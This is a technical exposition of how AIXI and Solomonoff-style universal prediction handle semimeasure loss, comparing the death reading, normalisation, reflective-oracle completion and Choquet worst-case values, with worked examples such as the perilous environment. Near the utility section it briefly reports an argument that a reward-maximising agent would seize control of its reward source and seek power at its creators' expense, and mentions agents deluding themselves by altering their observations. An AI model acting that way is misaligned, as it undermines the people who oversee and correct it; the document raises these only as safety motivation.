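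None of this applies to actions that AIXI never takes. Suppose one action is always safe, another amounts to jumping off a cliff, and AIXI never jumps. The hypothesis that jumping is fatal and the hypothesis that it is harmless then give every percept the same probability, so their relative weights never change. AIXI can thus become certain that it will go on living while still believing that a jump would kill it. It would become confident of surviving dangerous actions only by taking some and surviving.

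### Does a silent program describe a dead agent?

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a chance of death. A program can stop producing output for reasons unrelated to the agent. The universal mixture loses some probability after every finite history, and the loss is probably relatively large after histories that a short program can print in full before it stops. The agent might be destroyed after one of these histories, but many others end only where a simple rule for the data stops applying.

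The identification can also fail in the other direction, because AIXI could expect its own destruction without expecting the history to end. AIXI is modelled as separate from its environment, and its hypotheses concern only the percepts it receives. A hypothesis on which a fire destroys AIXI's hardware might predict blank observations forever afterwards, with actions that no longer affect anything.

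This second mismatch affects the agent's decisions only if the percepts after its destruction carry a nonzero reward. Blank percepts with a reward of 0 are the same as the absorbing state in the equivalence proof. But if a broken sensor kept reporting a reward of 1, AIXI would regard its own destruction as the best possible outcome.

### Solomonoff's normalisation

If a silent program has merely stopped forecasting, one can ignore it and rescale the predictions that remain. Solomonoff's normalisation does this one symbol at a time. It assigns 1 to the empty string, and after a string x it gives the next symbol b the probability

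ν_norm(b | x) = ν(xb) / Σ_c ν(xc).

To normalise an environment, one divides the probability of each percept by the total probability of all percepts that could follow the same history and action. The result is undefined if that total is zero, as it is after a jump from the cliff. The total is never zero for the universal mixture, because it gives every finite sequence of percepts a positive probability.

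The formula assumes that the missing probability would divide in the same proportions as the probability that remains. This is the same as conditioning, at each step, on one more symbol arriving, which differs from conditioning on the sequence never stopping. Suppose a belief gives 0 and 1 a probability of 1/2 each as the first symbol, then loses half of the probability on sequences starting with 0 and none on those starting with 1. Normalisation leaves the probability of 0 as the first symbol at 1/2. Conditional on the sequence never stopping, it is (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3.

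Rescaling the mixture can also give a different result from rescaling its components. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight, and one predicts a 1 with certainty while the other predicts a 0 with probability 1/2 and otherwise predicts no symbol. The mixture gives 1/2 to the symbol 1 and 1/4 to the symbol 0, which normalise to 2/3 and 1/3. If each hypothesis is rescaled before mixing, both symbols get 1/2. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, acknowledge that normalisation is not unique but consider Solomonoff's version the most attractive, philosophically and technically. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that any method of redistributing the lost probability is canonical.

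Normalisation removes the implicit value of zero that the death reading gives to the missing probability. Since the probabilities now add up to one, adding a constant to all rewards no longer changes any decision. But the agent also stops distinguishing between an action whose consequences it can predict and one about which it has almost no opinion. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0.5 for ever. For another, the belief assigns a probability of 0.01 to a reward of 1 for ever and leaves the other 0.99 unassigned. On the death reading, the second action is worth 0.01. After normalisation it is worth 1, so the agent prefers it to the first.

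Normalisation also makes the universal mixture less computable. The raw mixture is lower semicomputable, but the normalised version is only limit-computable (or "approximable"), which means that a program's estimates converge to the right value but may rise and fall on the way. The normalised version cannot be lower semicomputable, because every universal belief with that property has some loss. Lattimore and colleagues point out that normalisation doesn't make prediction harder, because a predictor needs conditional probabilities, and those of the raw mixture are also only limit-computable.

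### Predicting selected bits

Most theorems about universal prediction hold with or without normalisation, but Lattimore and colleagues found one that depends on it. They consider a sequence of bits in which every even bit repeats the odd bit before it, while the odd bits may be anything. If no program, even a randomised one, can generate the odd bits, then the true source of the sequence is not among the computable hypotheses. Solomonoff's convergence theorem therefore does not apply, even though it is easy to learn to predict the even bits.

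The same structure occurs in online classification, where a learner sees an image of a character, guesses which character it is, and then sees the answer. The labels may follow a simple rule given the images, even if no simple or computable rule generates the images. Hutter had asked whether universal prediction can learn such partial patterns, and the question had stayed open for six years.

The positive theorem concerns a computable rule that, given the bits so far, either predicts the next bit or abstains. If the rule makes infinitely many predictions on some sequence and is never wrong, the probability that the normalised mixture assigns to the predicted bits tends to 1. This holds even if the sequence as a whole is not computable.

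To see why, let M(x) be the probability that the output of a universal program fed on coin flips begins with x. This is Solomonoff's form of the universal mixture. Some programs print a wrong bit where the rule makes a prediction. Because the rule is computable, we can cut off each such program's output at its first mistake, which gives a program that prints one finite string and stops. The programs that print exactly x have a total weight of 2^(−K(x)), up to a constant factor. Along every infinite sequence, this weight becomes negligible compared with M(x). Lattimore and colleagues took this fact from an unpublished result by Steffen Lempp and three co-authors. Changing the last bit of a string changes its complexity by at most a constant, so the weight behind the wrong bit vanishes relative to the weight behind the right one.

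Lattimore and colleagues construct a sequence in which each even bit copies the bit before it, yet the raw mixture M's probability for the correct even bit does not converge to 1. The construction relies on the fact that M can be approximated only from below. For a given n, it starts with the empty string and, whenever the rising estimate for one of the two possible extensions exceeds 2^(−n), appends the other symbol. Each step excludes at least 2^(−n) of probability, so the process stops after finitely many steps, at a string z whose extensions each have probability at most 2^(−n). But a program can carry out the process from n alone, so M(z) is at least about 2^(−K(n)), which shrinks only about as fast as 1/n². For large n, almost all of the probability at z is therefore missing from its extensions. Joining such strings together and doubling every bit gives the sequence.

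The failure does not affect someone who simply guesses the likelier bit, because normalisation does not change the ratio between the probabilities of 0 and 1. M's probability for the correct even bit also stays above some positive constant. But the failure matters for an agent that has to put a price on a prediction. Suppose a bet pays 1 if the next even bit is a copy. On the death reading, there is some price below 1 at which the agent would refuse the bet infinitely often, although the bet never loses. With the normalised mixture, it would refuse only finitely often at each price below 1. Reading the lost probability as a chance of stopping is a mistake here, because the data continue past every point at which the mixture loses probability.

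The proof covers only binary sequences and gives no rate of convergence. Lattimore and colleagues left open whether the theorem extends to patterns that are themselves random, or to rules that abstain by computing forever.

### Completion by a reflective oracle

Normalisation fills each gap by a formula, but a gap can also be filled by stipulation, as long as it is filled the same way for every program that refers to it. In computability theory, an oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions for a program. A reflective oracle answers questions about the behaviour of randomised programs that may consult the same oracle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) defines reflective oracles for programs that take a string and output 0, 1 or nothing. Each query asks whether a given program, on a given input, outputs 1 with probability above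 a given number p.

- If the program outputs 1 with a probability above p, the oracle answers 1.
- If it outputs 0 with a probability above 1 − p, the oracle answers 0.
- Otherwise the oracle may give either answer, or choose at random.

Letting the oracle answer at random avoids a version of the liar paradox. A program can query the oracle on whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 than 0, then output the opposite of the answer. Either fixed answer would be false. If the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs each symbol with probability 1/2, and the oracle breaks no rule.

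A program might output 1 with probability 1/4, output 0 with probability 1/4, and otherwise run for ever, like the half-lost semimeasure at its first symbol. The oracle must then answer 1 for every p below 1/4 and 0 for every p above 3/4, but its answers from 1/4 to 3/4 are unconstrained. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which the answers switch from 1 to 0 at a single threshold q. A program can locate q by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. The completed belief assigns probability q to 1 and 1 − q to 0.

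Since q lies between 1/4 and 3/4, the completion gives each symbol at least its original probability. The same holds for every string, so the completed belief belongs to the core of the semimeasure. An agent with this belief that must choose between a sure 0.4 and a bet on the symbol 1 will bet if q is above 0.4 and take the sure 0.4 if q is below it. Another reflective oracle could have a different q and lead to the opposite choice.

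The core also contains distributions that no such completion produces. One of them puts the entire missing half of the probability on the endless sequence 000…, which raises the probability of a second 0 after a first to 5/6. An oracle leaves that probability at 1/2, because no probability is missing after a first 0.

Wyeth and colleagues also note that the completion depends on the program as well as on its output probabilities, so an oracle may complete two programs differently even when their probabilities are identical. Two agents with numerically identical semimeasures could then value the same bet differently because their code differs. Normalisation avoids this problem because its formula uses only the probabilities.

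The first proof that reflective oracles exist gave no way to construct one, but Leike and colleagues describe a procedure that converges to one. At stage k, it assigns rough answers to the first k queries, runs the programs in those queries for k steps, and checks the answers for consistency. It then extends them to the next query, and backtracks if no consistent extension exists. The answers settle, so some reflective oracle is limit-computable, as the normalised mixture is. Reflective oracles cannot decide in general whether programs halt, because too much information is lost when they answer at random.

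### A grain of truth

A learner's belief contains a grain of truth if it gives positive weight to the way the other agents actually behave. It is hard to find a large class of policies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. Leike and colleagues illustrate this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better in a single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They consider the policies that cooperate until some fixed step, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. The best response to any belief about these policies is also a policy of this kind. This is no longer true if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move.

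AIXI has the same problem, because its hypotheses don't include an environment that contains a second AIXI. Leike and colleagues solve this by taking all programs with access to one reflective oracle and completing each of them. A program with the oracle can compute the universal mixture over this class, so the completed mixture is also a member. An agent can also use the oracle to choose actions. To compare two actions α and β with optimal values between 0 and 1, it takes a program that outputs 1 with probability (V(α) − V(β) + 1)/2 and asks the oracle whether that probability is above 1/2. The answer identifies the better action, and if the two are equally good, either is optimal. An environment that contains other agents of the same design therefore belongs to the class.

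This does not repair AIXI's own mixture. The programs in the new class output one symbol at a time, so their conditional probabilities are lower semicomputable when they don't use the oracle. AIXI's class requires only the probabilities of whole strings to be lower semicomputable, and it contains semimeasures that no such program produces. The new class does include every computable measure.

In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that Bayesian players who know the rules of an infinitely repeated game, and whose beliefs contain a grain of truth, come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by changing policy. Wyeth and colleagues say that the 2016 paper did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's version of the problem, and they provide one.

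If the players also have to learn the game, a grain of truth is not enough. In Leike and colleagues' example, two agents play matching pennies, in which one wins if the pennies match and the other if they differ. One agent repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails, while the other always plays heads and so wins only a third of the time. The second agent could do much better, but each agent has a dogmatic prior that makes any departure from its habit look worse than continuing, so neither changes. Agents that use Thompson sampling draw a hypothesis at random according to its current weight and follow the best policy for it, which makes them explore enough to avoid this problem. Leike and colleagues prove that these agents converge to approximate equilibria even in unknown games.

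Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles for agents that predict their own actions along with their percepts. The oracles allow these agents, too, to hold consistent beliefs about one another.

### Experts that predict only at some times

A reflective oracle also helps with predictors that are deliberately incomplete, such as a "sleeping expert", which predicts only when it is awake. A Bayesian mixture needs a probability from every hypothesis at every step, so one has to decide which probabilities to use for the expert while it is asleep.

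Giving each symbol a probability of 1/2 is not neutral. Suppose one expert predicts every odd bit correctly and another predicts every even bit correctly, each with certainty, and each gives both symbols 1/2 when asleep. Starting from equal weights, the mixture gives the correct odd bit a probability of 3/4. The first expert's weight then rises to 2/3, so the mixture gives the correct even bit a probability of 2/3 · 1/2 + 1/3 · 1 = 2/3. The weights are then equal again, so the mixture repeats these two probabilities forever, even though one of the experts predicts each bit correctly with certainty.

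The problem disappears if a sleeping expert uses the mixture's prediction as its own. Its weight in the mixture then stays constant while it sleeps, and in the example the mixture predicts every bit with certainty. But the expert's prediction now depends on the output of a mixture that includes it, and a reflective oracle makes this self-reference possible.

Chiang and Wyeth prove a guarantee for the universal mixture built with a reflective oracle. It applies to any division of a sequence into segments, with an expert assigned to predict each one. A predictor's loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the actual symbols. The mixture's total loss exceeds the experts' combined loss on their own segments by at most the complexity of the switching times and of the experts, plus a constant. The guarantee requires no assumption about the true environment, and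 each expert may use everything that happened before its segment began.

For the ordinary universal mixture, Chiang and Wyeth prove only a weaker bound, in which the segments are independent of one another. They have not proved that the stronger guarantee fails for this mixture, but they take the negative result about selected bits as a sign that the mixture cannot match experts that alternate forever.

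Another option is to leave the sleeping expert's missing predictions unspecified. The expert then corresponds to the credal set of all distributions that agree with it whenever it is awake.

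## Reading the gap as ignorance: the worst case over a credal set

Wyeth and Hutter apply this idea to semimeasures. They let the probability missing after a string x belong to any continuation of x, which gives a credal set. Under maximin, the value of a policy is then the Choquet integral of its utility. If the lowest possible reward is 0, this value equals the recursive value. Otherwise, the two values can differ, and the agent may choose differently.

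### From strings to whole sequences

A semimeasure gives numbers only to events of the form "the sequence begins with x". An agent's total reward depends on the whole sequence, so its belief also has to cover events such as "the symbol 1 appears at least once". Wyeth and Hutter's extension theorem makes this possible. Let ν be a semimeasure that assigns 1 to the empty string. Exactly one probability measure P on the finite and infinite sequences then satisfies, for every string x,

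ν(x) = Σ_y P(xy) + P(x…).

The sum runs over all finite strings y, including the empty one. P(xy) is the probability that the sequence is exactly xy, and P(x…) is the probability that it begins with x and never stops.

The probability of stopping at x therefore equals the semimeasure loss at x. A sequence that begins with x either is x itself or begins with exactly one of the strings xa, so subtracting the formulas for all the strings xa from the formula for x gives P(x) = ν(x) − Σ_a ν(xa). To show that P exists, Wyeth and Hutter use Carathéodory's extension theorem, which extends a measure from simple events to all events built from them.

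When a semimeasure comes from a coin-flipping program, P is the probability distribution of the program's complete output, which may be a finite or an infinite string (*Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, 2021).

*Randomness and Semi-measures* (2013) compares a semimeasure to a flow through a binary tree. In this picture, the loss at x is the amount that leaks out at x, and P(x…) is the amount that passes through x and never leaks out. The half-lost semimeasure loses 1/2 at the root and nothing later. Another example from the paper assigns ½ · 2^(−n) + ½ · 4^(−n) to every string of length n. It loses 1/4 at the root, a total of 1/8 at the strings of length one, 1/16 at the strings of length two, and so on. Both semimeasures lose 1/2 in total, though at different places, and spread the other 1/2 evenly over the infinite sequences.

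With P available, one can extend ν to any event S about infinite sequences:

ν(S) = P(S) + Σ P(x), summed over the strings x whose infinite continuations all lie in S.

The half-lost semimeasure assigns 1 to the event containing every infinite sequence. It assigns only 1/2 to the event that at least one 1 appears, because the lost half might belong to the sequence 000…. Other extensions of ν exist, but Wyeth and Hutter note that only this one fits the interpretation of the loss as stopping.

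### The core of a semimeasure

The core of ν is the set of all probability distributions p over infinite sequences that satisfy p(S) ≥ ν(S) for every event S. The term has a related meaning in cooperative game theory. *Properties of the core and other solution concepts of Bel coalitional games* (Grabisch and Lorenzini, 2026) defines the core of a game as the set of ways to divide the total payoff that give every group of players at least what that group can earn by itself.

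If p(x) ≥ ν(x) for every string x, then p belongs to the core of the semimeasure ν. Any event S consists of non-overlapping events of the form "begins with x", each as large as possible within S, and a remainder that contains no such event. On the non-overlapping events, p is at least ν by assumption. On the remainder, ν equals the part of P that never stops, and the inequality for strings ensures that p is at least as large as that part everywhere.

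Wyeth and Hutter also describe the core informally, as the set of distributions obtained by spreading the probability lost at each string x in any way over the infinite continuations of x. For the half-lost semimeasure, each member is an equal mixture of the fair-coin distribution and an arbitrary distribution. The probability that the first symbol is a 1 can therefore be anything from 1/4 to 3/4, as in the earlier bet.

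A semimeasure extended in this way is a belief function, the central concept of Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer's theory of evidence. A belief function assigns masses to sets of outcomes as well as single outcomes. A mass on a set represents evidence that the outcome is in the set, without indicating where. The belief in an event is the total mass of the sets that lie inside it, and its plausibility is the total mass of the sets that overlap it. For a semimeasure, the loss at x is the mass on the set of all infinite continuations of x. The event that the first symbol is 1 has a belief of 1/4 and a plausibility of 3/4 under the half-lost semimeasure.

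The theory is simplest when there are finitely many outcomes, but there are infinitely many infinite sequences. According to *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016), only a special class of belief functions on infinite spaces comes from choosing a set at random. The belief functions of semimeasures are in this class, because P's output determines the set. If the output is a finite string, the set contains all its infinite continuations, and if it is an infinite sequence, the set contains only that sequence.

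*How to assess coherent beliefs* (Petturiti and Vantaggi, 2021) studies when an agent can use such beliefs as betting prices without exposing itself to a sure loss. Suppose an agent prices a bet on "the first symbol is 0" and a bet on "the first symbol is 1" at 1/4 each. If it sells both, it receives 1/2 and must pay 1 as soon as any symbol appears. The paper avoids this loss by assuming that people may learn only that the outcome lies in some set, and that a bet pays only if the whole set lies inside the winning event. If nobody learns the first symbol, neither bet pays, and the agent keeps its 1/2. An AIXI agent, however, sees its next percept unless the history ends. It can therefore use ν(S) as a price for buying a bet on S, as in Walley's interpretation of lower expectations, but not for selling one.

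Many credal sets are not the core of any semimeasure, just as some are not the core of any capacity. Suppose an agent knows only that the second bit of a sequence copies the first. The lowest probability of every non-empty string is then 0, because the sequence might begin differently. A semimeasure with these values loses all its probability mass at the empty string, so its core contains all distributions, including those under which the second bit never copies the first.

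### The worst continuation of a stopped history

If a utility function u is never negative, its Choquet integral adds up the values ν(u ≥ b) over all levels b:

∮ u dν = ∫ ν(u ≥ b) db, for b from 0 to infinity.

Wyeth and Hutter show that this equals the ordinary expectation of a function u_min under P. For a finite string x, u_min(x) is the infimum (greatest lower bound) of the utilities of x's infinite continuations. For an infinite sequence, u_min equals u.

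By the formula for ν(S), the number ν(u ≥ b) is the probability under P of getting either an infinite sequence with a utility of at least b or a finite string whose continuations all have a utility of at least b. These are exactly the outcomes for which u_min is at least b. So ν(u ≥ b) = P(u_min ≥ b) at every level b, and adding up the levels gives

∮ u dν = ∫ u_min dP.

In other words, each history that stops receives the utility of its worst continuation. *Envelopes of equivalent martingale measures and a generalized no-arbitrage principle* (Cinfrignini, Petturiti and Vantaggi, 2021) gives the corresponding formula for a finite number of outcomes, which is the sum over sets of each set's mass times its lowest payoff.

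The formula also shows why the integral is the minimum over the core. An adversary who decides where the lost probability goes would minimize the agent's expectation by moving the loss at each x to the worst continuation of x. It could not lower the expectation further, because the probability lost at x has to stay among the continuations of x.

As a consequence, the Choquet value under a mixture of semimeasures is the weighted average of the values under its components. This is because the mixture's probability of stopping at x is the weighted average of the components' probabilities of stopping at x, while u_min(x) does not depend on the semimeasure. In the earlier example of two equally weighted hypotheses, a bet that pays 1 on the symbol 0 has a worst-case value of 0 under the hypothesis that assigns probability 1 to the symbol 1, and 1/2 under the one that assigns probability 1/2 to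 0 and leaves the rest unassigned. The worst-case value under the mixture is 1/4, the average of the two. Normalisation lacks this property, as the same example showed.

### Valuing the half-lost semimeasure

Suppose the utility of an infinite sequence of bits is the number between 0 and 1 that it represents in binary, so that 1000… has utility 1/2. Under the half-lost semimeasure, P stops at the empty string with probability 1/2 and otherwise produces fair coin flips, whose average utility is 1/2.

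The worst continuation of the empty string is 000…, with a utility of 0. The Choquet value is therefore

1/2 · 1/2 + 1/2 · 0 = 1/4.

The best continuation, 111…, has utility 1, so the highest expectation over the core is 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. Normalisation restores a fair coin at every step and gives an expectation of 1/2.

On the death reading, the value is 1/4 + u₀/2, where u₀ is the utility the agent assigns to a sequence that stops at once. This equals the Choquet value if u₀ is 0. An agent that considers stopping worse than any continuation might set u₀ to −1, which gives −1/4, lower than the expectation under any member of the core. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that the death reading allows more value functions than the Choquet integral can express.

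The semimeasure that loses probability at every length also loses 1/2 in total and normalises to a fair coin, but its range of expectations is narrower, from 1/3 to 2/3. If its sequence stops after a few bits, those bits are already fixed, so the adversary can choose only the rest. When the utility depends mainly on early events, a loss near the start lowers the worst-case expectation more than the same loss later.

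Worst-case values do not add up as ordinary expectations do. Suppose a second payoff is 1 minus the number. By symmetry, its worst-case value is also 1/4, so the two values sum to 1/2, but an agent that receives both payoffs always gets exactly 1. Grabisch and Lorenzini call this property superadditivity, meaning that the Choquet value of a sum is at least the sum of the Choquet values.

### Why the Choquet value can equal the recursive value

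Let the sequence be a history and the utility be the discounted sum of its rewards. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a policy's Choquet value equals its recursive value if the possible rewards form a finite set of non-negative numbers that includes 0.

The proof has three steps:

1. If a history stops after t percepts, its worst continuation has a reward of 0 at every later step. The utility of that continuation is the discounted sum of the rewards already received.
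2. The Choquet value is therefore the expectation under P of all rewards received before the history stops.
3. The probability under P that the interaction begins with a history h is ν^π(h), whether or not it stops later. Adding up the expected reward at each step gives Σ_t Σ_{h of length t} ν^π(h) · γ_t r_t, which is the recursive value.

So an agent whose rewards lie between 0 and 1, with 0 possible, makes the same choices whether it treats the missing probability as its own death or as ignorance about which it assumes the worst. Wyeth and Hutter call the equality almost a coincidence, since the worst continuation happens to yield exactly what the recursive value assigns to death.

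If the lowest possible reward is some other number m, the adversary continues a stopped history with m at every step. Let D be the expected discount weight of the steps that the history does not reach, which is the sum over all t of γ_t times the probability that the history stops before the reward at step t. Then

Choquet value = recursive value + m · D.

If the policy ever loses probability, the Choquet value is therefore higher than the recursive value when m is positive and lower when m is negative.

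### The perilous environment

Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the difference with what they call a perilous environment. The agent has two actions, 1 and 2, and each action's reward equals its number. Action 1 is safe. Action 2 ends the history with probability 1/2 before the agent receives the reward. The discount factor at step t is 2^(−t), so the factors add up to 1.

A policy that always chooses 1 receives a reward of 1 at every step and never loses any probability, so its value is 1 on every reading.

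A policy that always chooses 2 receives its t-th reward with probability 2^(−t). The possible results are as follows.

| Rewards before the history stops | Probability | Discounted sum received | Sum with all later rewards equal to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 3/2 | 7/4 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 7/4 | 15/8 |
| k | 2^(−k−1) | 2 − 2 · 2^(−k) | 2 − 2^(−k) |

The iterative value counts only histories that reach the horizon. The probability of reaching a horizon of m steps is 2^(−m), and no history has a total reward above 2, so the value tends to 0 as m grows.

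The recursive value is the average of the third column:

Σ_t 2^(−t) · 2^(−t) · 2 = 2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

The Choquet value depends on which rewards are possible. If they are 1 and 2, the worst continuation gives reward 1 at every step, and the value is the average of the last column, which is 4/3. The formula gives the same result, because D is Σ_t 2^(−t) · (1 − 2^(−t)) = 2/3, so the value is 2/3 + 1 · 2/3 = 4/3.

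Normalisation removes the chance of stopping altogether. Action 2 then pays 2 at every step with certainty, and the policy is worth 2.

| Definition of value | Always 1 | Always 2 | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative | 1 | 0 | Always 1 |
| Recursive | 1 | 2/3 | Always 1 |
| Choquet, possible rewards 1 and 2 | 1 | 4/3 | Always 2 |
| Choquet, possible rewards 0, 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 | Always 1 |
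| Normalised | 1 | 2 | Always 2 |

Switching between the actions does not help on the recursive or Choquet definitions. Suppose the best policy from some point onwards is worth w, on a scale where a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1. If the possible rewards are 1 and 2, action 1 is worth 1/2 + w/2 on either definition. Action 2 is worth 1 + w/4 on the Choquet definition, so it is better whenever w is below 2, which is always the case here. On the recursive definition, action 2 is worth only 1/2 + w/4, so action 1 is always better.

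### A reward that the agent never receives

The two Choquet rows of the table describe the same environment and policies, and differ only in whether the designer has listed 0 among the possible rewards. Neither policy ever receives a reward of 0 before the history stops, but listing it lowers the value of always choosing 2 from 4/3 to 2/3 and reverses the agent's choice.

Adding an outcome with probability zero doesn't change ordinary expected utility. On the credal reading, the extra reward does not have probability zero, because the lost probability may belong to any continuation that the designer's list allows. The list therefore becomes part of the agent's belief about what might happen after its hypotheses stop predicting.

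In the version with rewards 1 and 2, action 2 is the better choice whether or not the agent is pessimistic. If the history never ends and every reward is at least 1, always choosing 2 cannot do worse than always choosing 1. Its expected value over the core runs from 4/3 to 2, so it has the higher expected value under every member of the core. Once a reward of 0 is possible, the range runs from 2/3 to 2. Always choosing 1 has a value of 1, which lies within that range, so the choice depends on the decision rule. Maximin selects always choosing 1, maximax selects always choosing 2, and Hurwicz's rule selects always choosing 2 if the weight on the lowest expectation is below 3/4.

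More generally, if the lowest listed reward is m, always choosing 2 has a Choquet value of 2/3 · (1 + m), which exceeds 1 only if m is above 1/2. If the designer adds a reward of −100 to the list as a precaution, the value falls to −66, even though the perilous environment never gives a reward of −100. For AIXI, the list affects the value of every policy, because the universal mixture loses some probability after every history.

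### Subtracting a constant from every reward

Martin and colleagues showed that subtracting a constant from every reward can turn an agent that avoids death into one that seeks it. The same thing happens in the perilous environment. If the designer subtracts 2 from every reward, action 1 yields −1 and action 2 yields 0.

| Definition of value | Always 1 | Always 2 | Better policy | Changed by the subtraction? |
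|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative | −1 | 0 | Always 2 | Yes |
| Recursive | −1 | 0 | Always 2 | Yes |
| Choquet, possible rewards −1 and 0 | −1 | −2/3 | Always 2 | No |
| Choquet, possible rewards −2, −1 and 0 | −1 | −4/3 | Always 1 | No |
| Normalised | −1 | 0 | Always 2 | No |

The recursive ranking reverses because stopping still counts as 0, which used to be worse than any reward and is now as good as the best one. On the Choquet definition, the worst continuation becomes worse by the same amount as everything else. Every value falls by exactly 2, so the ranking stays the same. (For negative utilities, one can add a constant that makes them non-negative, take the Choquet integral, and subtract the constant again.)

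For the same reason, the Choquet agent never strictly prefers an action that is certain to end the history. Such an action is worth the lowest possible reward at every remaining step, so no alternative can be worth less. In the earlier example, subtracting 1 from every reward made ending the history (worth 0) better than carrying on (worth −0.7). If the possible rewards originally ranged from 0 to 1, ending the history is worth −1 under the Choquet definition, so the agent carries on.

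This protection depends on shifting the list of possible rewards along with the rewards. Suppose the designer lists −1, 0, 1 and 2 and leaves the list unchanged after the subtraction. Before the subtraction, always choosing 2 is worth 2/3 − 2/3 = 0, and the agent prefers the safe policy, which is worth 1. Afterwards, always choosing 2 is worth 0 − 2/3 = −2/3, and the agent prefers it to the safe policy, which is now worth −1. Fixing a wide reward range in advance can therefore bring back the reversal.

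### Continuations that contradict the policy

In Wyeth and Hutter's definition, the worst continuation of a history can be any sequence of actions and percepts, including actions that the agent's policy would never take and rewards that break the environment's rules. In the perilous environment, the adversary can continue a stopped history with a reward of 1 after action 2, although every reward so far has equalled the action. If the adversary had to follow the agent's policy and keep each reward equal to the action, a policy of always choosing 2 would receive a reward of 2 at every step. Its value would then be 2, as it is after normalisation.

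Letting the adversary change the agent's own actions helps the agent keep to its plans. Suppose the percepts follow the half-lost semimeasure. After the first symbol, the agent can take a sure payment of 0.4 or a bet that pays 1 if the second symbol is 1. A plan to bet has a worst-case value of 1/2 · 1/2 + 1/2 · 0 = 1/4. A plan to take the sure payment has a worst-case value of only 1/2 · 0.4 + 1/2 · 0 = 0.2, because the adversary can extend the empty history to one in which the agent bets and loses. The agent therefore plans to bet. After the first symbol it still prefers to bet, because the conditional probability of winning is 1/2, which makes the bet worth more than 0.4.

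If the adversary could choose only the percepts, the agent would plan to take the sure payment, since that plan is worth 0.4 whatever happens. But after seeing the first symbol and updating in the usual way, it would value the bet at 1/2 and abandon the plan. This conflict does not arise under Wyeth and Hutter's definition, because the utility of a stopped history is the same for every policy. The agent therefore maximises an ordinary expectation under P, and a plan that is optimal at the start stays optimal.

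## Utilities other than reward: when a best policy exists and how computable its value is

The Choquet value requires a utility for every infinite history, but it does not have to be a sum of rewards. Wyeth and Hutter therefore define AIXI for other utility functions, so percepts no longer need to contain a reward. A utility function u assigns a non-negative number to every infinite history and to every finite history at which the interaction might stop. The value of a policy is the ordinary expectation of u under P, the probability distribution from the extension theorem. Utility-based AIXI is the policy with the highest value under the universal mixture.

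The designer can freely choose the utilities of finite histories under the death reading, but not under the credal reading. There, a finite history x gets u_min(x), the utility of its worst continuation, so the designer chooses only the utilities of infinite histories.

Safety is one reason to want utilities other than reward, because an agent that maximises a reward signal may gain by taking control of whatever produces the signal. Wyeth and Hutter cite an argument that AIXI would seek power to do this, even at its creators' expense, no matter what rewards they chose to give it.

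### Earlier proposals

Bill Hibbard wanted to prevent self-delusion, in which an agent alters its observations to make them look good. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), he defines utility in terms of a model of the environment that the agent learns from its observations and actions. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he compares this to looking after his dogs, whose well-being he judges by his mental model of them, so he avoids delusions that would make the model inaccurate.

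Alex Mennen's 2012 post *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* makes utility depend on the program that runs the world and on the agent's actions. Mennen objects that a utility function of the history depends only on what the agent can see. This objection also applies to Wyeth and Hutter's definition, unless the utility function infers the hidden state of the world from the history, as Hibbard's does.

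Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents value surprise. The Shannon version, described in *AIXIjs* (2017), has utility −log ξ, where ξ is the probability that the universal mixture gave to the percepts, so less probable percepts have higher utility. Such agents can get stuck on noise. In an experiment in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), where a dispenser is the only source of randomness, the Shannon agent stays beside the dispenser. An agent that values information about which hypothesis is true keeps moving once it has nothing left to learn.

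Missing probability can also mislead a knowledge-seeking agent. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) gives an example with two equally likely environments. Action α produces the percept 0 in one environment and the percept 1 in the other, each with probability 0.1. Action β produces the percept 0 with probability 0.5 in both. Only α can reveal the true environment. But without normalisation, the expected surprise is 2 · 0.05 · log₂ 20 ≈ 0.43 bits for α and 0.5 · log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits for β, so the agent chooses β and learns nothing. With normalisation, the values are 1 bit for α and 0 for β.

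### Why continuity guarantees a best policy

A utility function is continuous if a long enough beginning of any infinite history determines the history's utility to any desired precision. A discounted reward sum has this property. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor at step t is 2^(−t), the rewards after the tenth step add less than 0.001. A function that assigns utility 1 to histories in which the agent takes action 1 infinitely often, and 0 to all others, is not continuous, because any finite beginning can continue into a history of either kind.

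The existence of an optimal policy also depends on the sets of actions and percepts being finite. The space of infinite histories is then compact, so for any error ε there is a single number n such that any two histories with the same first n steps differ in utility by at most ε. Two policies that agree for the first n steps therefore have values within ε of each other.

Some sequence of policies has values that approach the supremum, the smallest number that no policy's value exceeds. There are finitely many possible first actions, so infinitely many policies in the sequence choose the same one. Infinitely many of these also agree on what to do after every one-step history, and the same argument works for two steps, three steps and so on. The actions selected this way form a new policy. For every n, this policy agrees for n steps with members of the sequence whose values are arbitrarily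 close to the supremum. Its value must therefore equal the supremum, which makes it optimal.

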